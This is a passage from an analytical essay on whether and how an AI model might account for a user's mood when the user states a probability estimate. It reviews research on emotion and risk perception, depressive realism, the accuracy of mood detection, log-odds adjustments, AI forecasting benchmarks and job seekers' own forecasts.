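Guided re-estimation is harder to classify legally because its methods come from cognitive therapy. If the assistant helps the accountant list evidence for and against a forecast before a financial decision, it is doing what a careful financial adviser might do. If a company advertised the same exercise as a treatment for hopelessness, it would be much more likely to break the law. Guided re-estimation leaves the most thinking to the user, but it may also carry the most legal risk in Illinois, so a cautious developer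 might avoid it even where it would help.

Other states have gone less far. In 2025, Nevada restricted companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and limited what companies can do with users' data. Neither law covers how a general assistant should answer a user's pessimistic forecast.

The American Psychological Association has warned the public against using chatbots as a substitute for a mental health professional. Early in 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Evans, raised concerns with the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that pose as therapists and reinforce users' thinking where a clinician would challenge it. The same objection applies to simply agreeing with the accountant, although Evans was worried about people in much more serious trouble. When the association reviewed OpenAI's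 rules for teenagers, it encouraged developers to be more protective of younger users, which suggests that an assistant might question a 15-year-old's hopeless forecast more readily than an adult's.

A rule in the association's ethics code for psychologists is more directly relevant to flagging. Psychologists may generally give opinions about a person's psychological characteristics only after an examination adequate to support them. The code doesn't bind software, and any friend might say "you sound low tonight." But "your depression is making you overestimate the risk" is an opinion about someone's psychology, and a psychologist who knew the accountant only from one midnight message shouldn't give it.

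## Does mood distort probability estimates, and in which direction?

Nobody can see what the accountant would have said in a neutral mood, so psychologists study groups. They induce a mood in some people but not others, ask everyone the same questions, and compare the answers.

### Sad stories and unrelated risks

Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1983. They gave people short newspaper-style stories, some of which described one person's death in upsetting detail, and then asked how many Americans die each year from a list of causes. They expected a story about a disease to raise estimates for that disease and others like it. Instead, estimates rose across the list, about as much for causes unrelated to the story as for related ones. A happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount.

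In Johnson and Tversky's study, the feeling a story produced spread to risks that were not in the story, which suggests that the story did more than make its own subject easier to imagine. A quarrel with a sister could therefore affect the accountant's view of the job market.

Estimating how many other people die differs from forecasting one's own career. William Wright and Gordon Bower (1992) came closer to career forecasting by asking people in happy, neutral and sad moods how likely good and bad events were. Happy people gave higher probabilities for the good events and lower ones for the bad, while sad people did the reverse. The accountant and the founder both fit this pattern.

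But a bad mood raises the estimated probability of some unpleasant events more than others. As Västfjäll and colleagues recount, DeSteno and colleagues (2000) made some people sad and others angry, and their estimates shifted differently for saddening and angering events. A sad accountant might therefore overrate the chance of a long, lonely year at home, while an angry one might overrate the chance that their old employer will cheat them out of severance pay. The bias reversed among participants who put more effort into their answers, so its direction depends partly on how someone thinks the question through.

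Some newer evidence is weak. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Influencing Mechanism of Incidental Emotions on Risk Perception*, showed 20 postgraduate students pictures of everyday scenes and asked them to press a key whenever a scene looked high-risk. The students pressed it most often after upsetting film clips, but they all did the neutral round first, the cheerful round second and the upsetting round last. The number of presses rose with each round, so practice or tiredness could have produced the same pattern.

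Even the better experiments mostly compare estimates made by people in different moods, rather than checking those estimates against the facts. They show that mood changes estimates, but whether it makes them less accurate depends on whether they were too high or too low to begin with.

### Fear and anger

Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and outside one's control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty about what happened and a belief that people control how things turn out. In *Beyond valence*, Lerner and Keltner (2000) therefore predicted that fearful people would see more risk and angry people less. Because both emotions are unpleasant, this prediction challenged psychologists' long-held assumption that a mood's effects depend on whether it is pleasant or unpleasant.

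Ninety-seven students completed questionnaires measuring how prone they were to fear and to anger. They then filled in a version of Johnson and Tversky's survey, which they believed belonged to a different study. Told that 50,000 Americans die in car accidents each year, they estimated the number of deaths from 12 other causes, such as strokes and floods. Students more prone to fear gave higher estimates, and those more prone to anger gave lower ones. Neither relationship was strong. By a standard conversion of the published test statistics, fear explained about 6% of the variation in the estimates that anger did not explain, and anger explained about 4% of the variation that fear did not.

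This first study measured temperament, so something else about fearful people, such as having lived through more danger, could have explained their answers. Lerner and Keltner thought that explanation unlikely, because other research suggests that anger-prone people lead riskier lives. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they found the same opposing pattern when they induced the emotions experimentally. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

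The pattern also appeared outside the laboratory, when Lerner and other colleagues surveyed a national sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They prompted some respondents to dwell on their anger and others on their fear. Angrier people rated the risk of further attacks lower and favored tougher policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). Anger and fear also affected estimates of routine risks such as catching the flu.

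On average, the respondents put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 20%, which was far too high. Anger lowered these estimates, which made them more accurate. It would have the opposite effect on an accountant who is furious about being laid off, is certain that a better firm will hire them, and puts the chance of a year without work at 5%. An assistant that treated every negative emotion as a source of pessimism would lower that estimate when it should raise it.

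### How a feeling gets into a number

Lerner and Keltner describe two older explanations of how mood affects judgment. The first is mood-congruent memory. A mood makes memories with the same emotional tone easier to retrieve, and people then base their estimates on those memories. At midnight the accountant remembers the forty applications but not the recruiter who said to call back in January. The 90% estimate might be reasonable given what the accountant remembers, but those memories are a skewed sample of the evidence.

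The second explanation is that people use the feeling itself as information. It is easier to ask how you feel about finding a job than to work out the odds, so someone who feels terrible may take that feeling as evidence that the job market is bad. In studies of life satisfaction, people in good moods rate their lives more highly. The effect shrinks or disappears when they trace the mood to something irrelevant, such as the weather, though an assistant's remark about mood may not have the same effect.

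The difference matters to an assistant that asks for reasons. If mood has filtered the accountant's memory, the reasons will be one-sided, and the assistant may come to agree with the 90%. Specific questions, such as whether any employer has replied, could bring out facts the accountant left out. If the accountant instead based the 90% on a feeling, the reasons may be fair, but the estimate won't follow from them.

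Neither explanation in its simple form accounts for the gap between fear and anger, since both emotions are unpleasant. Lerner and Keltner propose that each emotion inclines people to see new situations the way they saw the one that caused it. They acknowledge that their first study couldn't separate this theory from the older ones, because angry people might recall different memories or treat their sense of certainty as information.

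The theory also implies that an emotion should lose its influence once someone has dealt with the problem that caused it, even if the feeling lingers. In one experiment, anger at a criminal made people more punitive in unrelated cases, but only if the criminal had escaped punishment. Anger at a former employer might likewise stop affecting the accountant's other judgments after a fair settlement.

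### The size of the shift

The most useful pooled figure comes from *The influence of fear on risk taking*, in which Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) combined 68 samples totaling 9,544 participants. Greater fear was associated with higher risk estimates and less risk-taking, with an average correlation of 0.22. The results varied a lot between studies, and the effect was larger in clinically anxious people.

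A correlation of 0.22 corresponds to a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, one fearful and one not. If estimates from people in the accountant's position had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the fearful group's average would be about 9 points higher. This conversion is rough, because Wake and colleagues pooled gambling choices with risk estimates and temporary fear with lasting anxiety. Even so, 9 points is a small part of the 60-point gap between 90% and 30%.

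A real layoff might affect estimates more than a film clip or a sad story, which produces a mild feeling that soon fades. But strong emotions tend to have obvious causes, and Västfjäll and colleagues argue that people are less likely to mistake such a feeling for a reaction to something else. On their account, the feeling may affect unrelated judgments more later, when it has faded into a vague mood and the person is no longer thinking about its cause. The accountant's estimate might then be affected more by last week's quarrel than by tonight's.

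### Depression and the green light

Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive therapy, predicts that depression distorts estimates more than a passing mood does, as one might expect since depression lasts longer. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported experiments that seemed to show the opposite.

They gave students a button and a green light. On each round a student chose whether to press the button, saw whether the light came on, and at the end judged how much control pressing had given them. The correct answer is the difference between two frequencies:

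control = P(light if pressed) − P(light if not pressed)

If a light comes on 75% of the time whether or not a student presses a button, the student has no control over it. But students who were not depressed tended to think they had some control when the light came on often or when it won them money. Depressed students judged their control much more accurately. Alloy and Abramson's title asked whether they were "sadder but wiser". The idea that mildly depressed people judge some things more accurately than other people do became known as depressive realism.

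One explanation is that depressed people press the button less. Suppose there are 40 rounds and the light comes on in 75% of them, whether or not the student presses. A student who presses 36 times sees the light follow a press 27 times and has only four other rounds for comparison. A student who presses 20 times sees the light 15 times after pressing and 15 times without pressing, which makes the lack of control obvious. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* presents evidence that depressed participants avoid the illusion because they act less, not because they reason better.

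Passivity is harmful when actions do have effects. Someone who always believes "nothing I do makes a difference" will be right when a light is rigged to ignore their actions, but will be wrong about many job searches. Some evidence suggests that depressed people also underestimate their control when they have it.

Michael Moore and David Fresco pooled 75 studies covering 7,305 people in 2012 and found only a slight overall advantage in accuracy for depressed people, of 0.07 standard deviations. Depressed and non-depressed people were both too positive on average, by 0.14 and 0.29 standard deviations respectively. The depressed group's advantage was 0.15 in studies that had no objective standard of accuracy, but just 0.03 in studies that had one. The second figure is the one to trust here, because the question is who sees reality more accurately.

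Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the light experiment with more than 380 people, some recruited online and the rest students, and could not reproduce the original result. Depression made little difference to the students' judgments. Contrary to Alloy and Abramson's finding, the more depressed online participants overestimated their control, according to SciTechDaily's *No, Depressed People Aren't Just More Realistic*.

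*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), the largest analysis so far, found an average effect in the opposite direction. Across 151 samples with 33,043 people, depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. If someone picked one depressed and one non-depressed person at random, the depressed person would be the less accurate of the two about 52.5% of the time, so knowing that someone is depressed helps very little in judging how accurate they are.

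The average also combines results that differ by task and by severity of depression. Yeung and colleagues found depressive realism more likely when people judged their own control, or when the task required complex analysis or concerned them personally. Distortion was more likely in people with severe clinical depression, on tasks that were simple or didn't concern the person, and when social information was ambiguous. Distortion also appeared more often in studies that never mentioned depressive realism, so researchers' expectations may have influenced the results.

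An adviser can't tell from these differences whether the 90% is realistic or distorted. The estimate is about the accountant and takes complicated reasoning, which favors realism. But it isn't mainly a judgment about control, and severe depression would favor distortion. The results apply more clearly to a remark like "the interviewer couldn't wait to get rid of me", because it interprets someone else's behavior. According to Asia Research News' *A depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*, people with severe symptoms did worse at reading others, but those with mild or moderate symptoms did not.

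*Depressive delusions* sets out a common compromise view that mild low mood makes people more accurate about themselves, while severe depression makes them too negative. The newer evidence supports the claim about severe depression better than the claim about mild low mood. Lam, one of the researchers behind the 2026 analysis, still advises against telling distressed people to think positively "because their perceptions could be right".

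### Checking forecasts against events

Judgments about a green light are a poor substitute for judgments about a job search. A better test is to have people forecast events in their own lives and then record what happens. If someone gives ten good events an average chance of 30% and five of them occur, the forecasts were too pessimistic by 20 percentage points on average.

Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) compared people's predictions with the events they later reported. Those with more depressive symptoms made more pessimistic predictions, and at high levels of symptoms the predictions were gloomier than events justified. Dolan (2026) likewise reports in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* that people with many depressive symptoms underestimated how likely positive events were to happen to them. This is depressive pessimism in the strict sense, since the forecasts were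 too low compared with the outcomes.

These results are better evidence on the accountant's question than the light experiments are. But they mostly concern everyday events over a short period, and people usually report the outcomes themselves. A depressed person who expects few invitations may also forget the ones that came, which would make their forecasts look more accurate than they were.

In an earlier pair of studies, David Dunning and Amber Story (1991) asked depressed and nondepressed students to predict events in their academic and social lives. Both groups were overconfident, but the depressed students' predictions came true less often. This was partly because they predicted unusual events more often, and partly because their optimistic predictions (that something good would happen or something bad would not) were less likely to be right than other students'.

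An assistant that talks a depressed user into a cheerful forecast could therefore make the error worse. If depressed people send fewer job applications, the base rate for all laid-off accountants will overstate a depressed accountant's chances of finding work, even if that person's own estimate is too low.

Researchers can sometimes check outcomes without relying on anyone's memory. In *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, participants estimated how likely other people were to choose them as a teammate, and the researchers later counted how often others did. More depressed participants had lower initial expectations. How often they were chosen didn't explain this, because the correlation between depression and being chosen was only −0.17 and could have arisen by chance. With 66 people, though, the study might have missed a modest link.

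But participants' expectations were almost unrelated to how often others chose them, with a correlation of 0.06 across the whole group. The less depressed participants had more optimistic expectations, but these predicted popularity no better than the expectations of the more depressed participants.

Depressed people can also misjudge how well they have already done. *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms* describes experiments in which people completed a task and then estimated the percentage they had got right. Depressed patients were about twice as likely as healthy participants to put themselves below chance, which on a task with two possible answers means doing worse than blind guessing. An accountant who says "I must have failed every screening test" may be making the same mistake, and the scores would show whether that is so, if the employers release them.

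### Elation and ordinary optimism

The founder's 95% estimate would be unremarkable even without the elation of signing a first large customer. In a survey from the 1980s, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg asked 2,994 new business owners for their chances of success. Of these, 81% put their chances at seven in ten or better, and a third put them at ten in ten. Recent good news cannot explain all of these high estimates. Elation may have raised the founder's estimate somewhat, but much of the founder's confidence is probably the usual optimism of people who start companies.

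One theory of why such optimism persists is that people learn more from good news than from bad. In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, told them the average rate for each, and asked again. People revised their estimates more when the average was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Suppose one person puts their chance of losing a job at 40%, hears that the average is 30%, and lowers the estimate to 33%. Another says 20%, hears the same average, and raises the estimate to only 23%. Both started 10 points from the average, but the first person moved 7 points toward it and the second moved 3.

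eLife's *Positive outlooks* describes experiments in France in which people estimated their risk of events such as illness or job loss. Groups tested before and after the Covid-19 pandemic gave more weight to good news than to bad.

Depression seems to weaken the pattern. Korn, Sharot and colleagues (2014) found that patients with major depression did not favor good news in this way. Tobias Kube and colleagues suggest that depressed people may protect their negative expectations by treating successes as exceptions, which they call "cognitive immunization". For example, an accountant who finally got an interview might decide that the firm must have been desperate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Depression May Cause Us to View Success as an Exception* reports that the evidence on how cognitive immunization works is mixed.

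The type of depression may also matter. Hedrih (2026), in *Persistent depression linked to resistance in processing positive information about treatment*, reports that people with persistent depression expected less from treatment than people with episodic depression, and that other patients' good reports raised their expectations less. In the study that Dolan reports, people with depressive symptoms became more hopeful when good things happened, but the change was easily reversed.

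Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) raised a serious statistical objection to the updating experiments. They argued that a perfectly rational person could appear biased in them, because people can have good reasons to think their own risk differs from the average. Suppose a woman believes that 20% of people will get a certain disease and puts her own risk at 40% because it runs in her family. She then learns that the average is 30%. Researchers who compare this with her 40% will count it as good news and expect her to lower her estimate. But the disease is more common than she thought, so this is bad news for her. If her family history still multiplies the odds by the same factor, she should raise her estimate to about 53%.

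Even when the news is sorted correctly, a small "optimistic" asymmetry can appear without any bias. Take someone who has sound reasons to put their own odds of a bad event at half the average. If they thought the average was 40% and learn that it is 30%, they should lower their own estimate by 7.4 percentage points. If they thought it was 20%, the same news should raise their estimate by only 6.5 points, even though they were wrong about the average by 10 points in both cases.

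Shah and colleagues also tested positive events, such as pleasant surprises, where an optimist should pay more attention to news that the event is common. They did not find this pattern. Defenders of the theory replied that the asymmetry still appears when the news is sorted with better methods, and another group found it even after including some of the same positive events. Many happy events also lack reliable base rates, so it is hard to say what people should have learned. The asymmetry may be real, but the early experiments probably don't measure its size well.

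None of this shows what elation itself does. Schulreich, Heussen and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of brief elation in *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*. Their 41 participants came in four times, a week apart, and chose between pairs of lotteries after hearing happy music, sad music, random tones or nothing. The screen displayed the exact probability of each prize, so participants didn't have to estimate it. They still chose the riskier lottery more often after happy music than after sad music or random tones, as if the larger prize had become more likely.

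Because the random tones also affected people's moods, the comparison with silence would be more informative, but the researchers' main findings aren't based on that comparison. Elation, like the impatience that sadness can cause, might therefore persist after an estimate is corrected. The founder could accept that the company has a 50% chance and still invest the savings.

### What an adviser can infer from a mood

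An adviser who knows only that someone is upset can't tell which way the mood has probably shifted their estimate. Fear would tend to raise the accountant's 90% estimate and anger would tend to lower it, while sadness would most affect estimates of sadder outcomes. People can also feel several of these emotions at once, and a layoff gives the accountant reasons for all three.

Mood's likely effect is also too small to fully explain either estimate. If fear had added the 9 points from the earlier illustration, the accountant's estimate in a neutral mood would have been 81%, still well above the 50% at which cashing out the pension starts to make sense. Taking 9 points off the founder's 95% leaves 86%, also far above the break-even point of 56%. If the effects were about this average size, removing them would not change either decision. Mood may affect the accountant much more than average,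 but an unfamiliar job market or a base rate they have never seen could just as easily explain most of the error.

A neutral mood doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. Moore and Fresco found that people who weren't depressed were too positive on average, and the new business owners were confident without any intervention by an experimenter. As an invented example, suppose that a large group of laid-off accountants all have a true 30% chance of being out of work in a year. Those in a neutral mood estimate 25% on average and those in a low mood estimate 34%, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group.

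Low mood has raised the average estimate by 9 points, but about 42% of the sad accountants still give a figure below 30%, and lowering their estimates would be a mistake. If an assistant subtracted 9 points from every sad accountant's estimate, the average would go from 4 points too high to 5 points too low.

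## Can an assistant tell when mood is at work, and does it have a better number?

To take 9 points off every sad accountant's estimate, an assistant would have to know which accountants were sad. It would also need reason to think that sadness had changed a particular estimate, and a more accurate figure to replace it. Having one of these doesn't guarantee having the others. A close friend may notice right away that the accountant is miserable but know nothing about hiring, while a labor economist could estimate the odds well without noticing the misery.

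### Recognizing a mood from text

A fair test of mood reading compares a reader's guess with the writer's own account. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked each post as neutral or as expressing one or more of 27 emotions. Other people and five AI models labeled the same posts. Averaged across the categories, writers agreed with 38% of the models' labels, and the models identified half of what the writers reported. Writers agreed equally often with the labels of human readers who shared their age group, gender and race, but those readers identified only 29% of what the writers reported. On sadness and grief, these readers did at least as well as the models.

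An assistant's task is easier in one way, because it only has to tell a low mood from an ordinary one, not pick from 28 labels. The models tested also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But people often post on social media to express their feelings, and an accountant asking about pension rules may express very little emotion.

Results for depression look better. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* reports that five models tested in 2026 identified it from participants' text with 77% to 86% accuracy. But such figures depend on how many people in the sample are depressed. If 80% are not, a program that always answers "not depressed" is 80% accurate.

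Researchers in this field also tend to work with far more text than one midnight message. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) used each person's first week of messages to a mental health chatbot and excluded anyone who had sent fewer than ten. Half of the rest had sent about 80 or more. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) used chats donated by 766 people who also completed a depression questionnaire. Although the researchers had an average of more than 200 conversations per person, they described patterns across groups and declined to classify individuals.

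Models recognize severe distress more reliably. Rein, Oathout and colleagues' *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. TIME reported the research in October 2026 in Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and listed what a good reply to each conversation would contain. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognizing the crisis, and the best met 93.3%. But in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met all of those criteria, it missed at least one step the clinicians wanted for directing the user to help.

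Every conversation in that set involved a crisis, so a model that detected distress everywhere would not have lost points on recognition. With the general public, the same model would often detect distress that wasn't there. Ordinary gloom is also harder to detect than the distress in these tests. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes separate tests in which leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

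A detector can also respond to the wrong thing. Rein and colleagues found that one model, as its provider served it, returned no reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user grew more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A mood detector with the same weakness would flag an accountant who swears about a former employer but gives sensible odds, and miss one who calmly writes that there is no point in applying.

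Even when a model correctly senses distress, experts disagree about what it should do next. Rein and colleagues' clinicians graded seven aspects of each reply and agreed least about recognition, at 75.1%. They disagreed about whether a reply had to name the distress or could show in other ways that the model had noticed it. This is close to the choice between flagging the accountant's mood and just answering kindly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports similar disagreement among psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health conversations for the company. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Since specialists disagree about roughly a quarter of replies to people in serious trouble, a settled professional view on how to answer a gloomy question about a pension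 is unlikely.

### False alarms

OpenAI also acknowledges that to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, it has to accept some false positives. Any detector faces this trade-off, and when real cases are rare, false positives can far outnumber them. OpenAI estimated that about one in 10,000 messages (0.01%) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector correctly judged 99% of the messages with such signs and 99% of those without. Out of a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag 9,999 others, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

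Mood-driven estimates are surely much more common than mania, but the same arithmetic applies. As an invented example, suppose that mood shapes 10% of the estimates users give, and that a detector catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 estimates:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood-driven | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not mood-driven | 90 | 810 | 900 |
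| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flags, or 47%, are right. Although the detector sounds quite good, an assistant that told every flagged user that mood was shaping their estimate would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If mood shaped 30% of estimates, 77% of the flags would be right. If mood shaped 10% but the detector wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest, 64% would be right. Developers could in principle raise the share of correct flags by checking for mood only where it is likely to matter, such as in messages sent soon after a layoff or a breakup. But they can't easily find out the true inputs. To measure how many mood-driven estimates a detector catches, they would first need to know which estimates were mood-driven, and that requires knowing what each person would have said in a neutral mood.

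### From a mood to its effect on one estimate

Detecting a user's mood is not enough to tell whether it has shifted their estimate. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 users are in a strong mood, and that it noticeably shifts the estimates of 100 of them. A perfect mood detector would flag all 300, but only a third of those users would have noticeably shifted estimates.

Some developers train models to spot distorted thinking directly. Researchers' standard list of distortions includes "fortune telling", which *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) defines as predicting negative outcomes with certainty. The accountant's 90% is a little short of certainty, but a labeler might well label it fortune telling.

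People can apply such labels fairly consistently. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), human raters' agreement on catastrophizing reached 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with 0.77 for severe distortions and 0.69 for mild ones. But agreement shows only that raters respond to the same wording, and they don't know whether the catastrophe was likely. An accountant who writes "nobody here will ever hire me" because both local firms are closing would get the same label as one who writes it after a bad night. The 2025 work acknowledges that the task has no objective ground truth and uses the consistency of a model's labels over repeated runs as a substitute.

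Zhao and colleagues cite the argument that AI systems learn from what people do, and that a good model of behavior may be a poor model of the mind because different states of mind can lead to the same behavior. The accountant's typed "90%" could come from gloom, but it could also come from forty rejections, a habit of rounding up, or a wish to sound prepared for the worst.

The same person's earlier estimates would be better evidence. If the accountant said 50% on Sunday afternoon and 90% on Tuesday night, and no employer replied in between, something else probably changed the estimate. An assistant with a memory of past conversations could notice this, but it would still have to ask what had changed, because the accountant might have spent Monday reading about layoffs at other firms.

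### The accountant's 90% in log-odds

If the assistant concludes that low mood has pushed the estimate up, it still has to decide how far to lower it. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points can give an impossible answer, such as −4% when 9 points are taken from 5%. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. After adding or subtracting any amount, the result still converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

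The accountant's 90% means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of about 2.20 (ln 9). Every other input here is illustrative. Suppose low mood adds 0.8 to a person's log-odds of a bad outcome, which at this point on the scale is about as large as the average effect of fear estimated earlier. Suppose also that the assistant is 60% sure the accountant is in a low mood, and that 25% of comparable accountants are still out of work after a year.

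| What the assistant does | Log-odds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the accountant's figure | 2.20 | 90% |
| Removes the full mood effect of 0.8 | 1.40 | 80% |
| Removes 60% of it (0.48), because it is only 60% sure of the mood | 1.72 | 85% |
| Averages the original figure equally with the 25% base rate | 0.55 | 63% |
| Removes the full mood effect, then averages with the base rate | 0.15 | 54% |

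These assumptions imply 80% if the accountant is in a low mood and 90% if not. For an assistant that can't tell which is true, 85% is the best available figure, though it is correct in neither case.

With these inputs, one ordinary fact about accountants moves the estimate by 27 points, while a guess about the accountant's mood moves it by 5. Even certainty about the mood would move it by only 10. The founder's case is similar. Subtracting 0.8 from the log-odds of 95% gives about 90%, while averaging those log-odds with the log-odds of a 50% base rate gives 81%. When time and the user's patience are limited, an assistant would usually do better to look up the base rate than to work out how the user feels.

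That conclusion fails if the mood effect is larger than 1.65, rather than 0.8. An effect of 1.65 would turn an estimate of 63% into one of 90%, and above that size, removing it would matter more than averaging with the base rate. Severe depression might have an effect that large. The conclusion also fails if the base rate is close to the user's own figure. If 85% of comparable accountants were still out of work, averaging would change the estimate only from 90% to 88%, so a correct adjustment for mood would change it more.

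The equal weights are the least secure assumption. If the accountant knows that both local firms are closing, a base rate for accountants in general may deserve little weight. If that weight is below about a quarter, the base rate moves the estimate less than the full mood adjustment does. A larger adjustment also isn't necessarily more accurate, since 63% could easily be further from the truth than 90% for that accountant.

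The choice of weights also affects whether cashing out the pension looks worthwhile. Cashing out breaks even at 50%, and none of the estimates in the table falls below that. To bring the original 90% down to 50%, the assistant would have to give the base rate twice as much weight as the accountant's judgment. Whether that weighting is justified depends on how well the base rate and the accountant's judgment each predict the outcome.

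### How well AI systems forecast

The best AI systems now forecast public events about as accurately as the best people. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. AI had already matched them in May on questions about data series such as economic statistics and stock prices. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to beat the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events and require more judgment.

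Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists objections to the benchmark's comparison of superforecasters with AI systems. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustments for questions they never saw. Many questions favor systems with fast access to data. And with several systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually come out ahead by chance. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also acknowledges that the human baseline is aging.

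A second competition, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares bots and people directly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. The two competitions test forecasting in quite different ways but have produced nearly the same result.

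The accountant is not a superforecaster, and AI models overtook ordinary people sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an earlier ForecastBench leaderboard on which the median public forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. The best model then, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and newer systems have since closed that gap.

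These results come from the best systems using careful methods. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. A chatbot that answers the accountant in ten seconds may do none of this. In the Metaculus competition, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

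### Forecasting one person's life

The facts relevant to a public question are mostly public too. Anyone forecasting an election, for example, can read the same polls. But whether the accountant finds work depends on what the accountant does next and on things no search will turn up, such as how the last interview felt, whether an old colleague has promised to call, and how far the accountant is willing to commute.

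Even detailed records of someone's life leave a lot about their future uncertain. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey, covering their education, jobs, families and health. From someone's history up to a given point, the model predicted the next type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a standard machine-learning method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, more than double the standard method's 15.0%. But its predictions of when a particular event would happen were off by 4.23 years on average. The accountant wants to know about the next twelve months, and the assistant has no life history to work from unless the accountant supplies one.

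A model without such training may have little information about individuals. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measured how many people's records a conventional algorithm needed to match a language model's predictions from the same personal details. For home ownership it needed about 600, so the model had a fair amount of relevant information. For hourly wages it needed only about 20. Predicting wages is closer to the accountant's question than predicting home ownership, though neither is a forecast of re-employment.

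The errors may also be largest for the people most likely to send gloomy messages. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four models' guesses about individuals' life satisfaction with survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models did worse than simple statistical methods and made their largest errors for the least satisfied people. The problem persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that guesses from six of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, varied much less than people's real answers.

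Some of that compression is good practice, since a forecaster who knows little about a person should stay near the average. But the assistant would be wrong to stay there after the accountant had explained why the average doesn't apply.

### What job seekers know about their own chances

The most relevant evidence comes from people in the accountant's position. In *Job Seekers’ Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2020) used a monthly Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked 948 unemployed Americans between 2012 and 2019 how likely they were to find work, then recorded who found it. When one person's stated chance was 1 percentage point higher than another's, the actual rate of finding work was about 0.5 points higher. Stated chances still predicted outcomes after the researchers controlled for many observable characteristics, so people evidently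 knew something about their prospects that those characteristics did not reveal.

This gives a rough way to choose the weights. Suppose newly laid-off accountants put their chance of still being out of work in a year at 25% on average, and that average is right. This accountant's 90% is 65 points higher. If each point above the average corresponds to half a point of added risk, the best estimate is about 58%, which is midway between 25% and 90%. The calculation goes beyond the evidence, because Mueller and colleagues compared stated chances with outcomes over three months, not a year, and an answer as extreme as 90% may be less informative than a moderate one. Still, it suggests that an assistant would be wrong to either ignore the accountant's figure or accept it as it stands.

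The survey is also evidence against assuming that unemployed people are too gloomy. People who had just lost a job were about right on average, while the long-term unemployed were too optimistic. Their real chances of finding work were much lower than those of the newly unemployed, but their stated chances were lower by only half as much. In a given month, 25.8% of people in their first six months of unemployment found work, compared with 12.7% of those unemployed for longer. Job seekers tended to underrate good prospects and overrate poor ones. An assistant that routinely cheered people up would therefore help some of the newly unemployed and mislead many of those who had been searching longest.

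In Mueller and colleagues' simulation, correcting job seekers' excessive optimism and pessimism about finding work cut the share of workers unemployed for more than six months by 2 to 3 percentage points. The assistant can supply the base rate, which most people have never looked up, and the effect of time spent searching, which many seem to overlook. The accountant has to supply the rest, so the assistant can't offer a better estimate than 90% until it has asked how the search is going.

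## When does correction become manipulation?

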